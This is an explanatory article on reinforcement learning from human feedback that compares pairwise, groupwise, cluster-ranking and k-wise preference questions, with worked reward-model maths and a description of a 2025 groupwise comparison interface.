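# Comparing groups or pairs of behaviours in reinforcement learning from human feedback

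## How do human comparisons train a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a computer system to do things that people can recognise but struggle to define. Developers show a person two short recordings of what the system did and ask which is better. A neural network learns to predict the person's answers, and the system then trains to score well on those predictions. Researchers have used the method on simulated robots, video games and language models. It often needs hundreds of answers to teach one simple skill. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking people to compare groups of behaviours, so that one answer can cover many. Whether this helps depends on how each answer is used in training, which is easiest to see when a person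 compares just two behaviours.

### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent in reinforcement learning is a program that acts in a real or simulated environment. At each step it receives a description of its situation (the state) and picks an action. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions, usually a neural network. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more of it. The total reward is called the return. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) uses the standard discounted return, which adds the current reward, γ times the next one, γ² times the one after that, and so on. Because γ is below 1, near rewards count for more than distant ones. The undiscounted total is enough for comparing finished policies.

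The Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with four body parts and three hinges, is a standard test case in this field. The state consists of the positions and speeds of those parts, and an action sets the torque on each hinge. The usual reward is high when the robot hops forward.

A reward formula is easy to write for hopping forward but hard to write for scrambling an egg, and it can use only what the robot's sensors measure. Engineers have fitted accelerometers to detect an opening door and thermal cameras to detect pouring, just to compute a reward. Even then, the agent may earn the reward in a way nobody wanted. Lee and colleagues found that the Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, reached the maximum score on its standard reward while walking on one leg. When trained on 200 human comparisons instead, it walked on both. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a reward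 for a Hopper backflip that took two hours to write and multiplied backward rotation by a few correction terms for height and speed. The robot trained on it did flip, but less elegantly than one trained on human judgements.

People could instead demonstrate the task, but this would be very difficult with a body like the Hopper's. They could also give each behaviour a numerical score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. A network that predicted comparisons also worked much better than one that predicted scores on the robotics tasks, but neither was consistently better in Atari games.

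### The feedback loop

Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, trained agents that needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to watch and reward live. They used a reward model, a network that learns from a small number of human comparisons and then scores the rest of the agent's behaviour. The person judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

1. The agent acts under its current policy, which at the start is random, and the system cuts the recordings into behaviours of one to two seconds.
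2. The system shows two of these to a person, who picks one, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell". It discards the pair in the last case.
3. The system stores the verdict with its two behaviours and fits the reward model to all the verdicts so far.
4. The agent continues training with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, except that the reward now comes from the reward model.
5. The changed policy produces new behaviours, and the system asks about those.

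In practice, the steps run at the same time. In the robotics experiments, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy, and the rest were requested less and less often as training went on.

People need to keep comparing behaviours throughout training, because each round brings behaviours that nobody has judged yet. When Christiano and colleagues collected all comparisons at the beginning, the reward model was trained only on the agent's clumsy early behaviour, and the agent later exploited the gaps in that training. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies.

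### From a verdict to a reward

A verdict is a choice, while the agent needs a number. The bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for inferring strengths from the results of paired contests. Chess ratings use the same idea: the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Here the players are behaviours. The reward model assigns a reward to every step of behaviour A, and the sum is R(A); likewise R(B). The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

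P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Suppose the model predicts a reward of 2 for A and 1 for B. Then P(A over B) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. The training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's verdict. If the person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the person picks B, it is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 0.81. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the sum of these losses over all stored verdicts, which raises the predicted reward of behaviours people chose and lowers that of behaviours they rejected.

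The formula depends only on the difference between the two predicted rewards, so predictions of 12 and 11 would give the same 0.73. A surprising choice affects the model more than an expected one. In the example, the gradient on each predicted reward has a size of 0.27 if the person picks A and 0.73 if the person picks B. These larger updates help the model correct its errors, but they also make a person's mistakes more damaging. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. With a predicted difference of 10, choosing the behaviour with the lower predicted reward would give a loss of 10 under the original formula and about 3 with this allowance.

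### Where errors come from

Kompatscher and colleagues model the person as a noisy judge. Each behaviour has a true value, and the person perceives that value plus a separate error for each behaviour, then picks whichever looks better. For example, if two clips are worth 10 and 8, and the person undervalues the first by 1.5 and overvalues the second by 1, the clips appear to be worth 8.5 and 9, so the person picks the worse one. If the first clip were worth 30, the same errors would not change the choice. In this model, wrong choices are therefore more likely when the two behaviours are close in value.

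People also make mistakes on easy comparisons, for instance by pressing the wrong key. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated judges, programs that answer comparison questions using the task's true reward, and gave each a different human weakness. One followed Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it erred mostly on close pairs. Another flipped 10% of its answers, however large the difference in reward. A third gave more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning. The two training methods they tested did fairly well with correct answers but often poorly with the first two of these judges. On a four-legged walking task, a judge that skipped pairs without any good behaviour, or that marked near-equal pairs as ties, was more useful than one that always picked the true winner. These results suggest that the quality of answers matters as well as their number, though each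 simulated judge had only one weakness and real judges presumably combine several.

### Which pair to ask about

A training run yields far more pairs of behaviours than anyone could judge, since even 100 behaviours make 4,950 pairs. In active learning, the system selects the pairs about which its reward model is most uncertain. Christiano and colleagues measured uncertainty by the disagreement among three reward models, each trained on a different random resample of the same human judgements. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, used each model to predict which behaviour the person would prefer, and showed the person the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance.

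If the three models give A probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is about 0.11 and the pair is a good candidate, because any clear verdict from the person will contradict at least one model. If all three give 0.5, the variance is zero and the system skips the pair. The models may be correct that the two behaviours are equally good, in which case the person's answer would add little.

This rule improves results on some tasks but not others. Its inventors called it a crude approximation and found that it made results worse on some tasks. In the PEBBLE experiments, Lee and colleagues saw a gain over random pairs on the four-legged robot and none on two simpler bodies. The B-Pref tests showed the same gain on the four-legged robot, even though the simulated judge had to call more of the selected pairs a tie. The extra ties hint at a tension, because the pairs that would teach the reward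 model most can be close calls, on which a noisy judge errs most. The table of selection methods in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the 2017 rule as using only ensemble variance, without accounting for how simple a question is or how much effort it takes to answer.

### The 2017 baseline

Christiano and colleagues tested the whole loop on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, then on a few behaviours that had no reward formula.

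| Task | Comparisons by people | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Each robotics task | 700 | Contractors; an author on two tasks |
| Each Atari game | 5,500 | Contractors |
| Hopper: repeated backflips | 900 | The authors |
| Half-Cheetah (a running robot): moving on one leg | 800 | The authors |
| Enduro (a driving game): keeping level with other cars | about 1,300 | The authors |

The contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and answered each question in three to five seconds on average. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Training the backflip took less than an hour of human time, or at most four seconds per question, while the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience in the background.

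With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robotics tasks. Human answers were 50% to 100% as efficient as flawless synthetic ones, except on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, where they were better. On Atari games, human answers often did only about as well as a set of synthetic answers 40% smaller, and the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level of Qbert. Labelling errors, disagreement between contractors and the uneven pace of their work may explain the weaker Atari results.

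These results are good evidence that the method works, but they are no basis for fine comparisons of efficiency. The researchers chose 700 as a budget and did not look for the smallest number of human answers that would be enough. Each curve with human feedback comes from a single run. A backflip has no true reward, so the evidence that 900 comparisons were enough is a video in which the robot repeatedly flips and lands upright.

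Later work taught similar behaviours with far fewer comparisons. Lee and colleagues' PEBBLE taught the Hopper a backflip with 50, compared with 900 in 2017, though nobody scored the two backflips on a common scale. The authors again made the comparisons themselves. PEBBLE let the agent explore before the first comparison, so that people had varied behaviour to judge, and it rescored all the agent's old experience whenever the reward model changed.

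### Why human time is the cost to reduce

Taken at face value, the 2017 figures do not show human labour costing far more than everything else. For an Atari run with about 5,000 comparisons, Christiano and colleagues estimated that five hours of labour at the US minimum wage cost about $36 and a day of computing cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further was already bringing diminishing returns.

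That conclusion depends on the wage. A specialist at ten times the minimum wage would cost about $360 for the same five hours, while the computing would still cost $25. Kompatscher and colleagues have in mind users such as doctors or game designers, whose judgement a cheap contractor cannot replace. Simulated experience also runs faster than real time, which is how the agent could get 70 hours of practice alongside less than an hour of questions. People watching clips can't be sped up in this way, and they spend part of the time for each answer working out what is happening. Christiano and colleagues noticed that this took a while with very short clips, and that answering time grew in proportion to clip length only for longer clips.

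PEBBLE tried to reduce the human effort needed by learning from fewer answers. The other option is to collect more preferences per minute of a person's time. At three to five seconds per answer, pairwise comparison yields 12 to 20 preferences a minute. This rate is easy to interpret when each answer gives one preference, but harder when a single judgement about groups gives several.

Speed matters little if the answers are wrong, so researchers also need the error rate, which is the share of recorded preferences that contradict the task's true reward. They can calculate it for a Hopper robot hopping forward but not for a backflip, which has no predefined reward. An answer that contradicts the reward formula is not always a bad judgement. On the Ant task, contractors were told to favour a robot that stood upright, and their answers trained a better agent than the synthetic answers, which contained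 no errors because they were generated from the true reward.

The last measure is policy return, the true reward that the trained agent collects. Researchers use this reward only to evaluate the agent, not to train it. Because returns on different tasks have different scales, B-Pref divides each one by the return of an agent trained directly on the true reward. A score of 1 therefore means that the agent trained on comparisons did equally well. Of these measures, return is the closest to what a user of the method cares about, but it also takes the most work to estimate precisely, because every additional data point with real people requires another training run and another round of questions.

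## What can people be asked besides "which of these two"?

A question that covers more than two behaviours usually takes longer to answer than a pairwise comparison, but each answer can supply more training data. Researchers have asked people to compare two groups, rank several clusters, rank individual behaviours or pick the best of a set. Reward models usually train on pairs, so most of these methods convert each answer into derived pairs. These are two-behaviour comparisons that the system infers from the answer without asking the person about each one.

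### Comparing two groups

Kompatscher and colleagues designed a groupwise comparison in which a person sees two sets of clips and says which is closer to the desired behaviour. Before answering, they can remove a clip that doesn't fit or move it to the other set.

The simplest conversion pairs every clip in A with every clip in B and records A's clip as the winner each time. Groups of m and n behaviours give m × n pairs, here 24. Kompatscher and colleagues take only max(m, n) pairs, here six, and choose them so that every clip appears at least once. Each of B's six clips appears in one pair, and each is paired with one of A's four clips, so at least one of A's clips is used more than once.

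Both conversions treat "A is better than B" as a claim about individual clips, but the person may only mean that group A is better on the whole. The simulated decision-maker that stands in for a person in the same study uses this looser meaning. It picks the group with the higher average reward and skips the question if the two groups' rewards overlap too much.

The difference matters when a group is mixed. Suppose the clips in A have true rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 3, and those in B have 6, 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1. A has the higher average, 6.75 against 3.67, so the person is right to prefer it. But A's weakest clip is worse than four of B's clips, so four of the 24 derived pairs are wrong. If the system draws six pairs at random under the max(m, n) rule, on average one will be wrong, the same share. Removing the weak clip from A would leave 18 possible pairs, all correct.

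A system can also use a person's choice between two groups without converting it into pairs. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated robot to find objects in a house while balancing five objectives, including speed and safety. The robot's policy can follow any weighting of the five, so the system only has to find the weights that suit the user. It shows the user two groups of recordings, each made with different weights. If the user prefers a careful group to a hasty one, the system rules out the weights used for the hasty group and searches among the rest.

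Here the verdict becomes a single constraint. In their analysis, Hwang and colleagues match each recording in one group with a recording in the other, and count a group as preferred if it wins more than a set share of these matches, always above half. The preferred group can therefore lose a few matches. The approach suits a problem with five unknown numbers but would be much harder to apply to a neural reward model with thousands of adjustable weights.

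In group relative policy optimisation, an algorithm for training language models, "group" means a batch of sampled outputs whose scores the algorithm compares, not a question put to people.

### Ranking clusters

In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022) asked people to rank several groups at once. The person sees a map of 2,000 states, each a single image of the robot, marks clusters of states that seem about equally good, and then ranks the clusters from worst to best. By ranking them, the person judges every state in a higher cluster to be better than every state in a lower one.

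The system uses every pair of states that follows from the person's answer. M clusters of S states each make M(M−1)/2 pairs of clusters, and each pair of clusters yields S² pairs of states, for a total of S² × M(M−1)/2. For example, four clusters of 20 states make six pairs of clusters with 400 pairs of states each, or 2,400 derived pairs. The reward model trains on them with the Bradley-Terry formula, as if the person had compared each pair of images separately.

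Zhang and colleagues first tried asking people to give each cluster a numerical score, which people found difficult, and to compare clusters two at a time, which worked less well than ranking several. The researchers did not expect the saving in human time to match the number of derived pairs, because many of those pairs would be similar and add little.

### Ranking individual behaviours

In k-wise ranking, the person orders k individual behaviours from best to worst. Unlike a group verdict, a ranking gives an order for every pair of behaviours shown, so it yields k(k−1)/2 derived pairs, or ten for five clips. The person doesn't need to judge all ten separately, because the four comparisons between neighbours in the ranking imply the other six.

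The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of options, k, but the question also gets harder. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) restricts its analysis to small sets because people can keep only a few items in mind. It cites a recommendation to ask for preferences over at most seven options, or 21 pairs.

A reward model can also learn from the ranking as a whole. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best of all k behaviours, then the best of those left, and so on. If R₁ is the predicted reward of the behaviour ranked first, R₂ that of the second, and so on, the probability of the ranking is

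P(ranking) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) + … + exp(Rₖ)] × exp(R₂) / [exp(R₂) + … + exp(Rₖ)] × … × exp(Rₖ₋₁) / [exp(Rₖ₋₁) + exp(Rₖ)]

With two behaviours, the only factor is the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose the model predicts rewards of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 for five clips, and the person ranks them in that order. The four factors are 0.64, 0.64, 0.67 and 0.73. Their product is 0.20, so the loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.6. Splitting the same ranking into ten pairs and adding up their Bradley-Terry losses gives about 1.7, so the two methods barely differ here.

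The two losses differ much more when the ranking contradicts the model. If the person enters the order backwards, the Plackett-Luce loss is 11.6, while the loss from the ten pairs is 21.7. Splitting the ranking into pairs treats one mistake as ten separate wrong judgements.

Splitting complete rankings into pairs still works. Zhu and colleagues proved that splitting a ranking and fitting it whole both converge on the true reward if that reward is a weighted sum of known features and people follow the Plackett-Luce model. With enough data, fitting the whole ranking gives the more precise estimate. OpenAI used splitting for InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human rankings.

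### Picking the best

People can also be asked to choose a single winner from a set. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) asked people to choose the best of four possible continuations of a text. They read the opening text only once for all four, so a larger set made better use of that reading time.

The probability of the choice is the exponential of the winner's predicted reward divided by the sum of the exponentials for all four, which is the first factor of the Plackett-Luce formula. Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model directly on this probability instead of splitting the answer into pairs. Splitting it would give k−1 pairs, here three, because the winner beats each of the others. A full ranking would give six, but the person would also have to order the three losers.

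*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same format, in which each record contains K responses and a label for the one the expert preferred.

### Verdicts, derived pairs and information

When judging how productive a method is, it helps to distinguish how many verdicts the person gave, how many pairs the system derived from them, and how much information the verdicts contained. A method can derive 2,400 training comparisons from one ranking without getting 2,400 times as much information as a method that produces a single comparison.

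Information theory sets an upper limit on the last number. One bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. The answer to a question with N possible answers provides at most log₂(N) bits. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for teaching robots from preferences, gives the example of two recordings of a car at an intersection, speeding up in one and slowing down in the other. Saying which is better provides at most one bit.

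| Question | Behaviours covered | Possible answers | Maximum information | Derived pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two? | 2 | 2 | 1 bit | 1 |
| Which of four is best? | 4 | 4 | 2 bits | 3 |
| Rank five | 5 | 120 | 6.9 bits | 10 |
| Group of 4 or group of 6? | 10 | 2 | 1 bit | 24 or 6 |
| Rank four clusters of 20 | 80 | 24 | 4.6 bits | 2,400 |

Choosing between two groups provides at most 1 bit, the same as choosing between two clips, even though the group choice can generate 24 training comparisons. Ranking the four clusters also generates more comparisons than bits, since the 24 possible orders limit the answer to about 4.6 bits. These limits assume that people make no errors. Someone who picks the wrong one of two clips 10% of the time provides at most about 0.53 bits per answer.

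Published counts of "preferences" can therefore be misleading. Kompatscher and colleagues taught the Hopper a double backflip from 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes, or about 30 a minute, compared with 12 to 20 a minute for pairwise comparison. But their count includes several pairs derived from each group comparison, while the pairwise figure counts each judgement a person made.

### Why derived pairs are not independent

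A single verdict determines all the pairs derived from a group comparison, so they are not independent observations. Among 24 separate pairwise comparisons, each with a 10% chance of error, two or three will typically be wrong, and the correct ones can outweigh them in training. If a person instead compares two cleanly separated groups and has a 10% chance of pressing the wrong button, all 24 derived pairs will be correct nine times out of ten and all wrong once in ten. The long-run error rate is 10% in both cases, but a wrong group verdict leaves no correct pairs from the same comparison to offset it.

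Statisticians call splitting a ranking into pairs "rank breaking", and have proposed several ways to handle the dependence between the pairs. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) analyses two of them. One keeps all the pairs from a ranking of k items but gives each a weight of 1/(k−1), so a ranking of five counts as 2.5 comparisons instead of ten. The other keeps only pairs that are independent under the Plackett-Luce model. For a ranking of five, this leaves two pairs if no clip may appear in more than one pair.

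Splitting a complete ranking into pairs and treating them as independent often does limited harm. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) found that this performed about as well as fitting each ranking whole. Splitting partial rankings, which leave some of the order open, is riskier. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) cites a proof that using all the pairs from such rankings can give the wrong result even with unlimited data.

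For example, suppose people see clips A, B and C and remove only the worst, which leaves a better group of two and a worse group of one. Their preferences follow the Plackett-Luce model, and the exponentials of the true rewards are 4, 2 and 1, so A should beat B in 67% of direct comparisons. People remove C 61% of the time, B 29% and A 10%. Each removal creates two derived pairs, in which the remaining clips beat the removed one. These pairs therefore compare A with B only when people remove one of the two, and A wins 73% of those comparisons. More answers would not bring this figure down to 67%, because the way the system creates the pairs exaggerates A's advantage over B.

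Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, corrected this kind of error by giving the pairs unequal weights that depend on the structure of the data. Group verdicts and cluster rankings also leave part of the order unspecified, so the warning is relevant to them. It does not apply exactly, because these analyses assume that people rank individual items, while people giving a group verdict may be judging ready-made groups.

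### What forming the groups adds

Choosing the better of two groups of clips gives the system at most one bit of information. If the person also sorts the clips into those groups by quality, the sorting may give it much more. There are 210 ways to divide ten clips into a group of four and a group of six, so the division could add as much as 7.7 bits.

How much of this the system gains depends on who does the sorting. In Kompatscher and colleagues' interface, a clustering program proposes groups based on how the robot moves, and the person can accept or edit them. Accepting a proposal takes little thought and adds little information about preferences. Moving a badly placed clip expresses a judgement and changes the training data. For example, if group A has four clips and group B has six, moving one clip from A to B leaves groups of three and seven, which give 21 possible pairs instead of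 24.

Some of the information in a grouping never reaches the reward model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people grouped states they believed had similar rewards, but the system made pairs only from states in different clusters. In the example with four clusters of 20, this leaves out the 760 pairs within clusters, which the system could in principle have recorded as ties.

### Why fewer pairs may train a better policy

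The all-pairs rule adds training data without taking more human time, but Kompatscher and colleagues found that the resulting policies often got stuck in local optima. A policy is in a local optimum when no small change improves it, although a very different policy would do much better. A Hopper that has learned to stand still may be in this position, since its first attempts at hopping are likely to end in a fall. The researchers switched to max(m, n) pairs, explaining that fewer pairs per verdict keep the reward model from overfitting, or fitting a poor reward too closely.

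One reason may be that the all-pairs rule gives large groups too much influence. Under this rule, comparing two groups of eight, the largest size in the simulations, produces 64 pairs, while comparing two groups of two produces four, so the larger comparison has 16 times the influence. Under the max(m, n) rule, the same comparisons produce eight and two pairs, so the larger one has four times the influence.

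This matters if the large groups show only obvious differences. Early in training, most clips show a robot falling over, and people can easily separate these from clips in which it stays upright. But a robot that learns only that standing is better than lying down will stand still. Kompatscher and colleagues point out that it also needs less obvious comparisons, such as between crawling forward and lying still. If all the pairs are used, those from a few easy judgements about large groups could outweigh these less obvious comparisons.

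The evidence for the max(m, n) rule is thin, however. Their article mentions the failed policies in one sentence and gives no figures. Zhang and colleagues also saw policies get stuck, but they suspected this was because the current policy kept producing similar states, which gave people too little variety to judge. So they had the robot start each episode with its current policy and switch to random actions partway through. They kept the all-pairs rule, and in three simulated tasks their agents still performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward.

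Those tasks were simpler because a single image was enough to judge the robot's success, and a simulated person gave most of the answers. The result shows that all-pairs training can work, but not that it would have worked for the Hopper. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train agents on the same verdicts under both rules and keep the variety of behaviours equal.

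## How does an interface let one person compare whole groups?

One answer can apply to many clips only if the clips in each group are about equally good. A person can choose quickly between a group of clips that show a robot hopping and a group that show it falling over. If both groups mix hops and falls, the person has to watch every clip, and some of the pairs derived from the answer will still be wrong. The agent's recordings arrive unsorted, usually 100 to 200 per round of questions according to Kompatscher and colleagues, so an interface for comparing groups has to arrange them before anyone has judged them.

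Interfaces usually rely on similarity between behaviours. If a robot's joints move in nearly the same way in two clips, the clips probably deserve nearly the same judgement. A program can measure this similarity without any human answers and place similar behaviours side by side on the screen. CLRVis, a cluster-ranking system that Zhang and colleagues built in 2022, draws a map on which the person outlines the groups. The 2025 interface by Kompatscher and colleagues instead shows a tree of ready-made groups.

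### Letting the person choose the questions

Both interfaces let people decide what to compare. Under active learning, the system makes that choice. *cVIL* (2024), which describes a data-labelling tool, notes that users can find this tedious and frustrating. In visual interactive labelling, people see a picture of the whole data set and pick the items to label.

In *Comparing Visual-Interactive Labeling with Active Learning*, Bernard, Hutter and colleagues tested the two approaches on sorting items into categories. They ran 16 active learning strategies and had 16 experts label items on a two-dimensional map. The experts did about as well as the strategies, and could do better if the map kept the categories well apart.

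Active learning also has a "cold start" problem. Before the first answers arrive, the model has learned nothing, so its uncertainty is a poor guide to what to ask, but a person looking at a map can already see clusters. In a related experiment, described in *Towards User-Centered Active Learning Algorithms*, Bernard, Zeppelzauer and colleagues found that choosing items from clusters and dense areas worked well early on, while strategies based on the model's current classification did better later. This suggests an interface should offer both free exploration and suggestions from the model.

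People also pick items for their own reasons, and Bernard and colleagues warn that a biased selection can produce a poorly trained model. Their experiments, in which people assigned categories, are only indirect evidence for reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people state preferences and the agent's behaviour changes from round to round.

### CLRVis: a map of still images

Each CLRVis map shows 2,000 states from episodes that mix the agent's current policy with random actions. To place similar states together, Zhang and colleagues train a neural network to turn each state's image into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that is similar for similar images. Comparing the images pixel by pixel would work badly, because a robot in the same pose but slightly further to the left would count as very different. They train the network with contrastive learning, which needs no human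 labels. Training makes the embeddings of two random crops of the same image more similar and those of different images less similar.

Two poses can look alike but differ in value, so after the first round of answers, CLRVis combines this embedding with one taken from the reward model. This moves states closer together if the reward model treats them similarly. In Reacher, a task in which a simulated arm has to reach a point, the map became easier to use over eight rounds. States with similar true rewards gathered together, and reward changed gradually from high to low across the map.

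If the reward model wrongly gives two kinds of state the same value, the map may place them together, and a person who doesn't check the images may put both in one cluster. CLRVis makes no pairs within a cluster, so the person's answer would not correct the mistake. The image embedding reduces this risk because it does not depend on the reward model.

The joined embedding has too many dimensions to draw, so CLRVis reduces it in two stages. Principal component analysis (PCA) first reduces it to the 50 directions in which the data vary most. A method called t-SNE then arranges the states in two dimensions, keeping each state close to its nearest neighbours where possible.

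The rest of the round goes as follows:

1. The person moves the mouse over the points, and the image for each one appears beside the map.
2. The person draws a loop, or lasso, around each cluster.
3. The person types the ranking into a text box.
4. CLRVis trains the reward model on the derived pairs.
5. The agent trains on the updated reward for another 100,000 or 250,000 steps, depending on the task, and CLRVis draws a new map.

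The main restriction is that each point is a single image, which shows posture but not movement. An image of an upside-down robot could come from a backflip or a fall. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the standard tasks with ones that a person can judge from a still. Half-Cheetah had to stand on its head instead of running, and Swimmer, a simulated jointed body, had to curl into a horseshoe. They also removed the usual penalties for too much torque, which a viewer can't see. Teaching a backflip would require an interface that handles video clips, which they left to future work.

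### Measuring how alike two movements are

Kompatscher and colleagues use one-second clips of 30 frames. Longer clips would give the reward model more information but would be harder for a person to judge. The system compares clips using the robot's recorded state, mainly the angles and positions of its joints, and ignores the pixels. A state can easily have 20 numbers, so a one-second clip can easily have 600.

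Clips are harder to compare when the same movement starts at different times. Suppose a robot's height in six successive frames is 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 in one clip and 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0 in another. Both show the same hop, but it starts one frame earlier in the second clip. The frame-by-frame differences are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, a total of 4.

Dynamic time warping avoids this by letting one frame match several frames in the other clip, as long as the order stays the same. Here it matches the first clip's first two zeros with the second clip's opening zero, the rise and fall of one hop with those of the other, and the first clip's last zero with the second clip's last two. The total difference is now 0. The method also works for clips of different lengths.

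*Interactive Reward Tuning* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, combined these distances with a t-SNE map to help people set the weights in a reward formula. Users select a cluster on the map and see a few sample clips and charts of how the robot's measurements change over time. Each chart shows the selected behaviours as a band. A narrow band means the behaviours are very similar, so the sample clips probably represent the whole cluster.

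In one example, a user wants the two-legged Walker to do the splits. One cluster has narrow bands, and its sample clip shows the robot keeping its body straight and falling over, so the user can dismiss the whole cluster. Another cluster contains attempts at the splits but has wider bands, so the user has to look more closely.

### From a map to a tree

On a map, people still have to find the groups themselves, which takes time and can introduce mistakes. Kompatscher and colleagues automate this step with agglomerative clustering, which starts with every clip in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until only one is left.

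These merges form a tree, with small groups of almost identical movements near the bottom and broader groups further up. A person could select all the clips in which the robot falls, or only those in which it falls backwards, if the clustering has separated those clips from the rest.

Clustering the clips directly also avoids the distortion of flattening the data. On a flat map, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another, so if four kinds of movement are equally different, any flat map will show some of them as more alike than they are.

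Kompatscher and colleagues tested whether the tree gives more uniform groups than a clustering program run on PCA and t-SNE maps of the same clips. They used ten runs of an environment with a known true reward and measured the variance of that reward within each method's groups. A low variance means that clips in the same group are about equally good.

| Comparison | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| Tree against PCA map | 6.54 | 0.0001 |
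| Tree against t-SNE map | 4.47 | 0.0016 |

The tree had significantly lower variance than either map. The t values come from a paired test, which uses the difference between two methods in each run. With ten runs, they correspond to an average difference of about 2.1 times the standard deviation of the differences for PCA and 1.4 times for t-SNE. The tree's advantage was therefore fairly consistent across runs, but the t values don't measure how much more uniform its groups were.

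The test supports using a tree for this interface, though it covers only one environment. Because a program did the grouping, the test does not show that people would form worse groups on a map. A person selecting clips with a lasso could check doubtful ones and leave them out.

The test also does not show that the tree is better than CLRVis. Kompatscher and colleagues criticise CLRVis for using t-SNE, which they say often fails to group similar behaviours. But their t-SNE maps used only the time-warping distances, while CLRVis uses learned embeddings that include information from the reward model. A fair comparison would require running both systems on the same task.

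### The exploration view and the comparison view

The 2025 interface has two linked parts. On the left, the exploration view shows the tree as concentric rings. Each segment of the innermost ring is one clip, and each segment further out is a group of the clips that lie between it and the centre. Kompatscher and colleagues chose this layout because it fits many clips on the screen and makes every group easy to click. It also leaves the centre free for lines between clips.

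Coloured lines mark comparisons the person has already made, with different colours for the preferred and rejected ends. These lines help the person remember what they preferred and avoid repeating a comparison. Grey lines mark comparisons the system suggests. The interface bundles lines that run in similar directions because hundreds of separate curves would be unreadable.

When the person clicks a group, its clips appear in the comparison view on the right. Suppose someone is teaching the Hopper to hop forward and selects a group of six clips and a group of four. All four clips in the smaller group show the robot hopping. Five of the six in the larger group show it falling over, but in the sixth it recovers and keeps hopping. The person moves that clip to the hopping group, leaving five clips in each, and marks the hopping group as better. The system derives five training pairs from this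 answer. The person can then choose the next two groups or ask for a suggestion.

The interface does not show the reward model's predictions, because Kompatscher and colleagues want people to follow their own preferences. In the labelling experiments, by contrast, Bernard and colleagues found that displaying information about the model's current state improved results. But a preference, unlike an item's category, comes from the person giving it. If the display influences that preference, the reward model may end up learning from its own earlier predictions.

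The grey lines are a compromise, since they show where the reward model is uncertain but not which behaviour it favours.

### How the system suggests groups

The system bases its suggestions on disagreement among three reward models, like the 2017 rule for choosing pairs, though here the models start from different random weights. Kompatscher and colleagues extend the rule to groups with a score:

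s = v_inter / (r × v_intra + ε)

- v_inter is the average variance between the models' predictions over all pairs that take one clip from each group. For groups of four and six, there are 24 such pairs.
- v_intra is the average variance over pairs of clips within the same group. The group of four contains six such pairs and the group of six contains 15.
- r is the size of the larger group divided by the size of the smaller one.
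- ε is a tiny number, such as 0.00000001, that prevents division by zero.

The system suggests the two groups with the highest score. Suppose v_inter is 0.9 and v_intra is 0.3. For groups of four and six, r is 1.5, so the score is 0.9 / (1.5 × 0.3) = 2.0. For groups of two and eight, r is 4 and the score falls to 0.9 / (4 × 0.3) = 0.75. Two groups of five would score 3.0. In all three cases, ε is small enough to ignore.

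The score therefore favours pairs of similarly sized groups where the models disagree about which group is better but agree about the clips within each group. The penalty for unequal sizes can be large in this formula, although the published article calls it slight. For a group of two and a group of eight to score as high as two groups of five, the models must disagree four times as much about which group is better.

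Groups of similar size are preferable because they limit how often any one clip is reused. Comparing two groups of five gives five derived pairs, and each clip can appear exactly once. Comparing groups of two and eight gives eight pairs, so the two clips in the small group must each appear four times on average. If one of them is unusual, it will have a large effect on the training data.

The formula doesn't work for comparing two single clips. A group of one contains no pairs, so v_intra would be zero and the score enormous. Kompatscher and colleagues write that zero variance never occurs in practice, which suggests that the system doesn't score such comparisons.

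A high score also does not guarantee a useful question. The models may disagree about two ways a robot can lie on the floor, and the answer would do little to teach it to walk. They may also agree but be wrong, since they learn from the same answers. The score will then be low, and the system is unlikely to suggest the comparison that would correct them.

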